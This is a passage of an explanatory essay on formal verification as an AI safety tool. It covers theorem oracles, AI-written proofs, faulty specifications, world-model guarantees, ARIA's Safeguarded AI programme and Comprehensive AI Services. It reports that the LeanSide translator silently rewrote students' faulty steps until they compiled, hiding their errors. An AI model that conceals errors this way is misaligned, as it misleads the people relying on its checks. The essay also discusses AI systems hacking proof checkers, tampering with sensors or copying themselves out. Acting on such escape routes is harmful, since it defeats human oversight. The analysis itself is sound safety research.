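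Another critic rejected the assumption of perfect security. The AI's hardware is part of the world, so a clever enough system might affect it in ways the designers had not considered, or find a flaw in the proof checker. The critic also argued that a solver that looks for harmful solutions is already misaligned, so making a superintelligent one safe would require solving alignment first. A weaker solver might still help with parts of that work.

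These objections concern what happens while the AI runs. They don't affect the factoring check or a correct proof, which remains valid even if a hostile system produced it.

### Would a safe oracle be useful?

*Relevant limited AI*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, raises a different objection. It grants that an oracle much like the one-bit version might be safe. If nobody can hack the verifier, people would gain trustworthy knowledge about which theorems have proofs. But nobody had described a plan for using that knowledge to protect humanity from other, more dangerous AI systems.

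Building only theorem oracles would avoid the danger, but Arbital argues that humanity can't coordinate well enough to restrict itself to one kind of AI indefinitely. An oracle would therefore have to stop other developers from building dangerous systems, and it has no obvious way to do so.

AI-generated proofs have since become far more useful. One concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers. If each has n rows and n columns, the standard method takes about n^3 steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Volker Strassen lowered the known upper limit on ω to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Many researchers expected ω to be 2.

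In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4 for complex numbers. Several mathematicians then proved this upper limit in other ways and extended it to every field (any number system with the usual rules of arithmetic). *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gave an explicit method. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better and that ω is therefore exactly 9/4.

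The November manuscript has 111 pages and depends on other new papers, but the Lean file that states its result is short and readable. The file defines which programs are allowed, counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication as one step, and gives the exponent as 9/4 over every field. A reader can therefore check what the theorem states without following the argument. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in another area of mathematics, none of which had a Lean proof, after someone found a sign error.

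The Lean statement is slightly narrower than the manuscript's theorem, which also allows programs to divide and gives a minimum number of operations for every size of matrix. Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, but the Lean check doesn't cover the manuscript's exact minimum.

AI systems have also proved properties of existing software. Anthropic and the start-up Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They used the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a claim about every input below a certain size, and Claude proved each claim in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

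Inputs could be up to 64 MB, which allows more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs. The proof covers all of them, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, conforms to its published standard. In another project, described in kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents wrote a new version of zlib in Lean and proved it correct.

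These results show that checkable answers from an untrusted system can be very useful. Even the one-bit oracle could have provided some of this value, since a library's users mainly need to know that a valid proof exists, but it would not have given them the bug fixes or the faster multiplication method.

The strategic objection still stands, because a theorem about matrices or a safer compression library doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. These projects also used Claude, which works as a general-purpose agent, rather than a system limited to theorems. The proofs made part of its output trustworthy but didn't restrict what else it could do.

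The best case for a wider benefit is probably in computer security. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. Software without memory errors would be harder for both human attackers and hostile AI systems to break into, but an AI could still do harm by persuading people or misusing access they had given it.

### A sorting program that loses the list

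A valid proof can still mislead people if the statement differs from what they had in mind. Suppose a company wants a verified program that sorts lists of numbers and writes this specification for its output y:

y_1 ≤ y_2 ≤ … ≤ y_n

A specification for a sorting program may require the output to be in order without requiring it to contain the numbers from the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. Lean would correctly accept a proof that it does.

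The company could add requirements one at a time. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3, but several wrong outputs pass the weaker specifications:

| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| In ascending order | The empty list |
| In order, with the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same length and the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
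| In order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | None |

The last specification fully determines the output, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes or forbid it from sending a copy of the list to someone else. Similarly, a natural requirement for compression is that decompressing a file must return the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement.

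Errors in mathematical statements can be less obvious. *The Faithfulness Gap* gives three Lean versions of a well-known theorem, which *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) states as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For example, a continuous curve above the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, has a highest point. The versions differ as follows:

- **Faithful:** if the set is not empty, it contains a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in the set.
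- **False:** the same, but without the condition that the set is not empty. An empty set has no points, so it has no highest one.
- **Trivial:** for every y in the set, there is a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y). One can always choose x = y, so this is true of any function.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. An AI that proved the third one would have proved nothing about maximums.

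Lean's conventions can also mislead people, because a statement that looks like ordinary algebra may have a different meaning. Every division in Lean must have a result, so 2/0 equals 0. Subtracting 3 from 2 also gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative.

### Proofs of nothing, and proofs with limits

A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that no case satisfies its conditions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One condition was meant to make N the smallest period of a repeating sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But it did not exclude zero, which always counts as a period because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the condition, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it. The document agent's specification in the PocketFlow project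 had a similar fault, since it restricted a record that was always empty.

AI systems can expose a mismatch between a formal statement and the intended question by finding a suspiciously easy proof. A system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of problem 124 from a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended.

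For software, the main risk is that readers overlook the limits of a correct statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions of the library proofs:

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | Other ways of using the 123 libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread | Several threads that use the same memory at once |
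| Programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The same code compiled for other processors |
| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Differences between the model and a real computer |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Other wrong results |

The last row matters even when all the other conditions hold. A library that decodes medical images could swap left and right without crashing. Still, the proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler that produced it. Because the specifications came from existing tests, Claude also had less opportunity to choose claims that were easy to prove.

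Many other projects prove things about a copy of a program instead. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote parts of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, in Lean. Python has no precise written definition to compare the program with, so the agents tested each copied function against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, or about 16 percent of CPython.

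The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Those bugs are in the real program, so finding them was useful even if some copies are imperfect. A proof that a copied function is correct depends more on the copy's accuracy, and the tests could have missed an input on which the copy differs from the original.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in specifications being seen as hard to write. They argue that AI-written proofs are excellent for finding bugs but don't by themselves show that code is correct, and that specification has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Keles (2026) similarly observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now ask what they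 can prove about a system instead of how to prove it.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Measured error rates vary widely, partly because researchers have counted different things. The highest figure is for unfiltered translations. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, which rejected 60.7 percent of its syntactically valid Lean statements because they failed a check of their meaning. The rejected statements did not enter the finished dataset, but the figure shows that valid syntax is weak evidence of a correct translation.

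Finished datasets contain fewer errors, but still enough to matter. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a standard test, were unprovable, and that many others had formal versions easier than the originals. Sometimes the mistake is in the source. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context during extraction.

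Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 10,318 entries from 13 versions of five datasets and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong, such as a false statement or contradictory conditions. These figures don't give a reliable error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and half of the 398 cases were unsound axioms in a single dataset. The checks also can't detect a sensible statement that answers a different question from the one intended.

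Such errors can distort test scores in either direction. Two AI provers had solved none of a set of 20 unprovable statements. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On another dataset, repairing statements that were too easy lowered the provers' scores.

Language models can help find these mistakes, but people still have to review the results. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct.

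A result from teaching is more worrying, because the translation hid errors that the check should have revealed. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and gives the students feedback. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so mistranslation was about eleven times as common when the student had made a mistake. In some of these cases, the student's faulty step did not compile in Lean, so the system kept revising its translation until it did. This corrected the mistake without telling the student, and Lean then checked a step that the student had not written.

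### An argument from incompressible cases

Even with a perfect specification, some true claims may have no proof. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that this limits any fixed verifier for AI behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because it has no pattern that would let a short program print it.

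Hasan encodes one AI interaction as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output obeys the policy. The theorem concerns any sound proof system whose proofs a computer can list. For every sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form:

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program that searches through all the system's proofs takes 10,000 bits, and n is one million. Writing down n takes only about 20 bits, so the whole program is far shorter than a million bits. If the system could prove the statement for some x, the program would eventually find a proof and print that x. But then a short program would have printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits.

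Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above some level of complexity. He instead recommends that AI systems supply a proof with each output.

The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It rules out proving that a case is both compliant and highly complex, but a verifier only needs to prove that it is compliant. Suppose a policy forbids a car from choosing a speed above 30 miles per hour. The camera images in the input may make x extremely complex, but the verifier can ignore them and compare the chosen speed with 30. It can certify every compliant case this way, however complex the images are.

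Hasan's formal verifier already takes a proof as part of its input, so the contrast with supplied proofs is also weaker than it appears. If the system contains no proof that a case is compliant, the AI cannot supply one.

Older results establish a limit of the kind Hasan describes. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent proof system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unproved. Franco and Gershenson proved that Turing's work has a similar consequence for agents that can run arbitrary programs. No fixed verifier can therefore settle every possible behaviour under every policy.

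This doesn't weaken the proofs that people or AI systems do find. A user can accept each case that comes with a valid proof and reject the rest, though some of the rejected cases will be safe. In mathematics, rejecting a case means waiting for a better proof, but a moving car has to do something even when its controller can't prove that any available action is safe.

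## Physical systems checked against a model of the world

Whether a car hits someone depends on its software and brakes, the road surface, and what people nearby do. A proof that the car is safe therefore needs a mathematical description of all of these. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such descriptions for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people.

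This approach combines a world model, which describes how the environment responds to the system's actions, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, provided the environment behaves as the model describes. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to establish that its outputs are safe.

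Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems, and they point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

### Outputs and outcomes

A verifier can check the claim "the controller never orders a speed above 30 miles per hour" by examining only the controller, because the claim is about its outputs. To check a claim about outcomes, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian", the verifier also needs a world model that describes what happens after each order.

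The ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks concerned the networks' outputs. When Bak and Tran added a world model, the equations of motion for two aircraft, they found that collisions were still possible.

A world model can be anything from a few equations to a huge learned simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

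| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can interpret |
| 2 | A learned model of causes and effects that people can test against existing scientific models |
| 3 | A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
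| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A model can treat different parts of one system with different levels of rigour. An engineer might have a rigorous model of a car's sensors but only a rough one of other drivers.

### A tank that must not overflow

A water tank is simple enough to work through completely. Suppose the tank is 200 cm deep, rain flows in at the top, and a controller can open a drain at the bottom. The controller reads the water level once a minute and opens the drain for the next minute if the level is above 180 cm. Otherwise it keeps the drain closed.

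The world model has two assumptions. Rain raises the level by at most 5 cm per minute, and an open drain lowers it by 8 cm per minute. If h is the current level, w is the rise from rain over the next minute, and u is 1 when the drain is open and 0 when it is closed, then

next level = h + w − 8u, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 5

The specification is that the level never exceeds 200 cm. There are two cases to check:

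- If the drain is closed, h is at most 180, so the next level is at most 185.
- If the drain is open, the next level is at most h + 5 − 8, which is 3 cm lower than before.

A level that starts at or below 200 cm is therefore still at or below 200 cm at the next reading, and by induction at every later one. The limits on the flow apply at every moment, so the water can't rise above the rim between readings either. The proof covers every possible pattern of rain without simulating any.

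The same argument works for any tank with rim height H, drain threshold T, maximum inflow w_max and drain rate d, as long as

T + w_max ≤ H and w_max ≤ d

If the sensor can be wrong by up to e, the first condition becomes T + e + w_max ≤ H.

Now suppose a storm raises the level by 10 cm per minute. If the controller reads exactly 180 cm, it keeps the drain closed, and a minute later the level is 190 cm. The drain then opens, but the water still rises by 2 cm per minute and reaches the rim five minutes later. The controller has followed its rule and the proof contains no error, but the proof doesn't apply to this storm. A lower threshold would only delay the overflow, because the drain is too small.

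An inflow above the assumed limit doesn't always cause a failure. At 7 cm per minute, both conditions still hold, and the controller is safe for any inflow up to 8 cm per minute. The designer could therefore have assumed a maximum of 8 cm and had a stronger guarantee without changing the system. With an assumed maximum of 10 cm, the proof would have failed unless the drain was bigger.

### Two ways to allow for uncertainty

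Engineers sometimes know roughly how often an assumption will fail. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the controller is safe whenever the model is right, Dalrymple and colleagues give the probability of staying safe for n steps as at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose that on any day, whatever happened before, the chance of rain above 8 cm per minute is at most one in 10,000. Over ten years, or about 3,650 days, the probability of no overflow is at least 0.9999^3650, or about 69 percent. A 99 percent guarantee would require a daily chance below about one in 363,000, or one day in roughly a thousand years. Nobody has rainfall records that long, so the designer would have to extrapolate.

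In other cases, nobody can give a meaningful probability. The model can then list a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to check the specification for each. For example, the limit on the tank's inflow allows any pattern of rain between 0 and the maximum. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would include everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predict what the pedestrian will do.

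Such a deliberately pessimistic model is easier to get right than a precise prediction, but it can rule out useful actions. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car may be provably safe only at very low speed. David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, considers "AI system does nothing" the most likely way for this kind of plan to fail. But he writes in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* that some valuable tasks can probably avoid the problem. One example is a robot that installs solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings, and talks to people only from a tightly structured script.

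### Where the model stops matching the world

In 2021, the rover Perseverance landed on Mars with software that engineers had formally checked. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

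Dickson argues that the gap is much wider for the AI threats people worry about most. Dalrymple and colleagues would like an AI system that can verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at that resolution would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

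Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describing the necessary biology as something like a thousand years of progress.

A commenter on Dickson's article replied that the proposal was narrower than this. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens only has to compare each order with a list, so it needs no model of the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues' paper includes both ideas, with list checking as an achievable early step and the general risk assessment as one of its more ambitious examples. Checking orders against a list is far more practical, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to include.

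Even if a proof about a machine is correct, the machine the buyer receives may not match the one in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous, intrusive inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that tamper-proof components, such as sensors that erase their secret keys if someone opens them, can replace some of these inspections. Someone would still have to verify that the factory built those components correctly.

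Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. AI clearly does help with proofs now; Claude, for example, has written proofs about 123 software libraries. But faster theorem proving doesn't supply the missing data on how a virus behaves in the body.

### Would the model have to be as clever as the AI?

A critic in a forum discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper made a more fundamental criticism. Suppose an AI writes software, and the specification forbids security flaws that nobody else knows about. If the world model can't distinguish flawed code from safe code, a pessimistic one would block all the code, and the AI would be useless. The critic argued that to avoid this, the model would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it was supposed to check.

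The critic also expected a detailed model to need a great deal of computation. If people can't run it on many inputs, they will probably struggle to prove anything about its predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They reply that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This is not very reassuring, because the AI's own model might be in a form that nobody can read or check. Their stronger reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

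A defender of the proposal in the forum discussion argued that the model needs to predict only what matters for the specification. Engineers don't need to model the climate to prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size. Similarly, a proof that an AI never tampers with a certain sensor or copies itself to an outside computer might not require a very detailed model. The critic answered that even a few safety-related quantities can depend on almost anything else in the world, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything.

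The tank example partly supports the defender. The proof doesn't simulate rain, so it needs no weather forecast, and it doesn't matter how much computation a simulation would take. But this works only because a single number, the maximum inflow, captures everything relevant about the weather. Nobody knows of a similar number for the effect of a chatbot's advice on someone's life.

The defender's other example was chess. The rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well, so people can trust a model of the rules even when they can't understand how the program plays. They could then try to prove that the program can't lose within a certain number of moves. If the model had learned the rules from data, they could also estimate how often it was wrong. But the proof can still take a lot of computation, and for a whole game it is far from feasible.

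davidad accepts much of the criticism about cost. Verifiers usually have to group an infinite number of physical states into a finite number of cells, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for aircraft. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. davidad doesn't expect existing methods to scale well, and hopes that AI systems will find better proofs, using a new mathematical framework for building large models out of smaller ones. He considers that framework the hard part. He gave an earlier and broader version of the plan only about a 30 percent chance of working in time.

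### Checking the assumptions during use

A system can also watch for signs that its world model is wrong. The tank's controller can calculate the inflow from two successive readings:

w = next level − h + 8u

In the storm, the level rises from 180 to 190 cm while the drain is closed, so w is 10. This is above the 8 cm limit, and the monitor can raise an alarm with 10 cm to spare. With the drain open, a backup system then has five minutes to shut the inlet.

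If the storm raised the level by 25 cm per minute, the water could rise from 180 cm to over the rim before the next reading, and the alarm would come too late. Someone therefore also has to show that the backup can take over in time, which requires further assumptions about how wrong the first ones can be.

Often the system can't simply be switched off. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or stop. The proof is easier for a shorter period, because it doesn't have to cover what might happen in later years.

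### The Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme to put these ideas into practice. The programme's first director was davidad.

Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would hold back any output without a valid guarantee. It suggested applications such as balancing energy networks, designing clinical trials and managing telecommunications.

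Under the programme, researchers would develop tools for writing world models and checking proofs, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning, and other teams would apply the results. ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory. It chose nine UK teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

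Since then, ARIA has dropped or changed two of the three parts:

| Part | Original plan | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Continues with a wider scope and the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications | Two phases of work on physical systems | First-phase projects run to completion, second phase cancelled in favour of cybersecurity |

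The machine-learning part of the Safeguarded AI programme ended just before the deadline for final applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad wrote that he would probably have rejected every team anyway. AI had progressed faster than he expected, and he thought companies' ordinary models would soon have most of the abilities the programme needed.

ARIA gave a similar reason for cancelling the second phase of physical applications. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers disproved. Ammann, who has replaced davidad as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is spending £22 million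 on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. davidad remains an adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

So far, ARIA's results on physical systems are preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. In software, the verification company Galois is developing Metron, a set of tests that measure how well AI systems can reason formally about code. ARIA has not reported a physical system in regular use that has the kind of guarantee it set out to demonstrate.

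The change of direction makes sense because code already describes a program's behaviour fairly precisely, whereas someone has to discover how a patient or a power grid behaves. It also means the programme has not yet tested the hardest part of the 2024 proposal. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup that researchers verify as a single system.

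Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but warns in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this can't replace work on AI safety. A verified phone is harder to hack, but the proof doesn't constrain what a powerful AI does with access that the phone's owner has freely given it.

### Driverless cars and their declared domain

Driverless cars already carry passengers without a proof that they will avoid collisions. Their developers rely on an operational design domain, a declared list of the conditions in which the car may drive itself. It can specify the area, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. For example, a developer might allow city streets in one mapped district at up to 45 miles per hour but exclude snow and thick fog. The developer then tests the car under those conditions and estimates how often it fails.

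The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. It can fairly easily compare its position with a map, but it needs cameras and other sensors to detect whether fog is too thick or workers have closed a lane. If conditions are getting worse, it can slow down, change its route or pull over. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitoring in their plan for driverless cars. Their car would follow a ranked set of rules within its domain and a smaller set of essential safety rules outside it.

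A car's domain and an ACAS Xu property's domain both limit the situations that a claim covers. For ACAS Xu, a program can decide whether an encounter is inside the domain by comparing five numbers with their limits. No exact formula separates a closed road from an open one, so the car's monitor can itself be wrong.

The evidence for the car's safety is also different, because it comes from crash records. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has published studies comparing its crash record with that of human drivers. Over many millions of driverless miles, its cars were involved in substantially fewer injury crashes.

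That is strong statistical evidence of a large benefit, and no proof about a world model has shown anything similar for a car on public roads. But the evidence is an average over past trips, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trip will be safe. It also provides less information about very rare events. If a certain kind of accident had never occurred in 100 million miles, the upper bound on its rate under the 3/n rule would still be about one every 33 million miles.

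Conditions can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them. A driverless car's crash rate could then rise even if its software and domain stayed the same.

Injury statistics also leave out failures in which no one is hurt. If a car drives into a closed construction zone on a freeway but hits nobody, the count of injury crashes doesn't change, even though the car has broken a rule that most human drivers would recognise at once.

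The developer could remove freeways from the operating domain immediately, without first finding and fixing the fault. Passengers would lose the faster routes. City streets also have construction closures, so the restriction would reduce the car's exposure to the problem but not eliminate it.

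## Can advanced systems be built from closed-world parts?

Most proofs about AI systems cover one component with a narrow job, such as choosing a turn for an aircraft. An advanced system would have to do thousands of different jobs, far too many for a verifier to check at once. Engineers usually build a system of that size from smaller parts and check each one separately. With AI, this works only if people can divide up the work, if the assembled system can compete with a single general agent, and if combining safe parts produces a safe system.

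### Comprehensive AI Services

The best-known proposal of this kind is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). CAIS is a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a particular task with limited time and resources. The collection can become fully general because developing new services is itself a task that services can perform. Drexler argued that it could do everything that the single agent many researchers pictured at the time could do, even though that agent would pursue long-term goals and rewrite itself until it far surpassed people.

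Suppose an airline wants software that predicts when engines need repairs. One service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others would propose designs, build the software, test it and monitor it in use. The finished software would only predict repairs and could not redesign itself. AI research could speed up in the same way, as services produce better components for other services, without any system modifying itself.

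Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system needs extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but each job ends when the translation is finished, and training rewards only quality and efficiency. He argues that such a system would have no use for long-term plans, however extensive its knowledge. Developers could also control what information each system receives, how large its model is and what it retains between jobs, without understanding how the model works internally.

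Translation is bounded, but it isn't a closed-world task, because people can submit any text and no rule decides whether a translation is right. Drexler regards this as an advantage, since developers can train a good translator without writing a formal specification of translation. But it also means that a verifier can't check much of CAIS. Ordinary software can enforce limits on a translation service's time, memory and connections, but nobody can prove that its translations are correct.

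He also does not claim that services are automatically safe. He sees no sharp line between services and agents, and warns that interacting services may start to behave like an agent. People could also use services to build the dangerous agents that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

### One model in many roles

In his 2019 report, Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, companies trained large general models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions. One critic later argued that this was the report's main omission. In 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had weakened, though he thought not refuted, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

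Drexler still considers the basic picture right. In *AI Prospects*, he describes being a generalist as one more specialised role (Drexler, 2025). In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that AI systems with several components have become dominant and that coordinating the components has become central. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services.

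That is a fair description of many current products, but one model in ten roles is not the same as ten independent parts. Suppose three services review a plan, and each misses a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. If they are the same model with different instructions, they may all miss the same flaws, so all three could miss it close to 10 percent of the time. Drexler's safeguards rely heavily on services that check each other, and he calls diversity among them essential. Developers can make copies of a model differ through further training and different prompts, but they would have to measure how independent the copies' mistakes are.

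### Dividing the work

Some tasks may not divide into parts that people can describe. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) uses his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it kept changing as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepts that an intelligent system may have parts, as a brain has lobes, but nobody assigned each lobe a known task. He expects divisions that a system learns for itself to work better than divisions that people can understand.

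Another critic suspected that tasks look separate mainly because human minds are limited. Drexler replied that most abilities have few direct connections to each other. Someone designing a chemical synthesis, for example, rarely needs ancient Greek at the same time.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, described an experiment to test how far people can divide up a difficult judgement. The method, called factored evaluation, works as follows:

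1. Two people read a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp.
2. A judge who hasn't read the article asks whether the plan could have worked. One reader tries to answer correctly, and the other tries to give a convincing wrong answer.
3. The judge can't tell which answer is right, so they ask a smaller question, such as what the best argument for one of the answers is. They again receive two competing replies.
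4. The questions get smaller until the judge can settle one by looking at a short quotation. That result then helps to settle the larger questions.

The hope is that a person could use the same method to train an AI on questions they can't judge directly, such as whether to have laser eye surgery.

In Stuhlmüller's example, the questions lead to a television programme whose presenters built a small boat from the material but doubted that the material would work for an aircraft carrier. Context could easily get lost here. If someone asks only whether the presenters built a working boat, the correct reply is yes, which supports the wrong answer to the original question. Whoever divides up the problem has to know that size matters and mention it.

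Mistakes also accumulate. If the main question has three sub-questions and each of those has three more, answering it takes 13 judgements. If each is right 95 percent of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 51 percent of the time. Asking several people each question would help, but it would cost more and wouldn't restore context that nobody passed on. When Stuhlmüller gave his talk, Ought had spent about six months finding a workable design, and he hoped for fairly conclusive evidence on limited kinds of questions within about a year. The example therefore explains the method but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

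Mathematics is much easier to divide into parts. In Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the intermediate theorems can serve as separate tasks. No context gets lost between them, because a formal theorem has to state every assumption it uses. Few other kinds of work have this property.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if people can divide up the work, they may not want to. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents, which act on information, will beat tools, which only provide it, on both cost and ability.

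The cost argument starts with the time that people take. If a person accounts for a share h of the time needed for each decision, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most

1 / h

If a human supervisor takes up half of a trading company's time, the company can therefore never more than double its speed without removing the supervisor. People can also become the weakest part of the system. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click.

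The argument about ability is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to do. Suppose an AI has to find a material's melting point, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It would need on the order of a thousand tests if it chose temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, which learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

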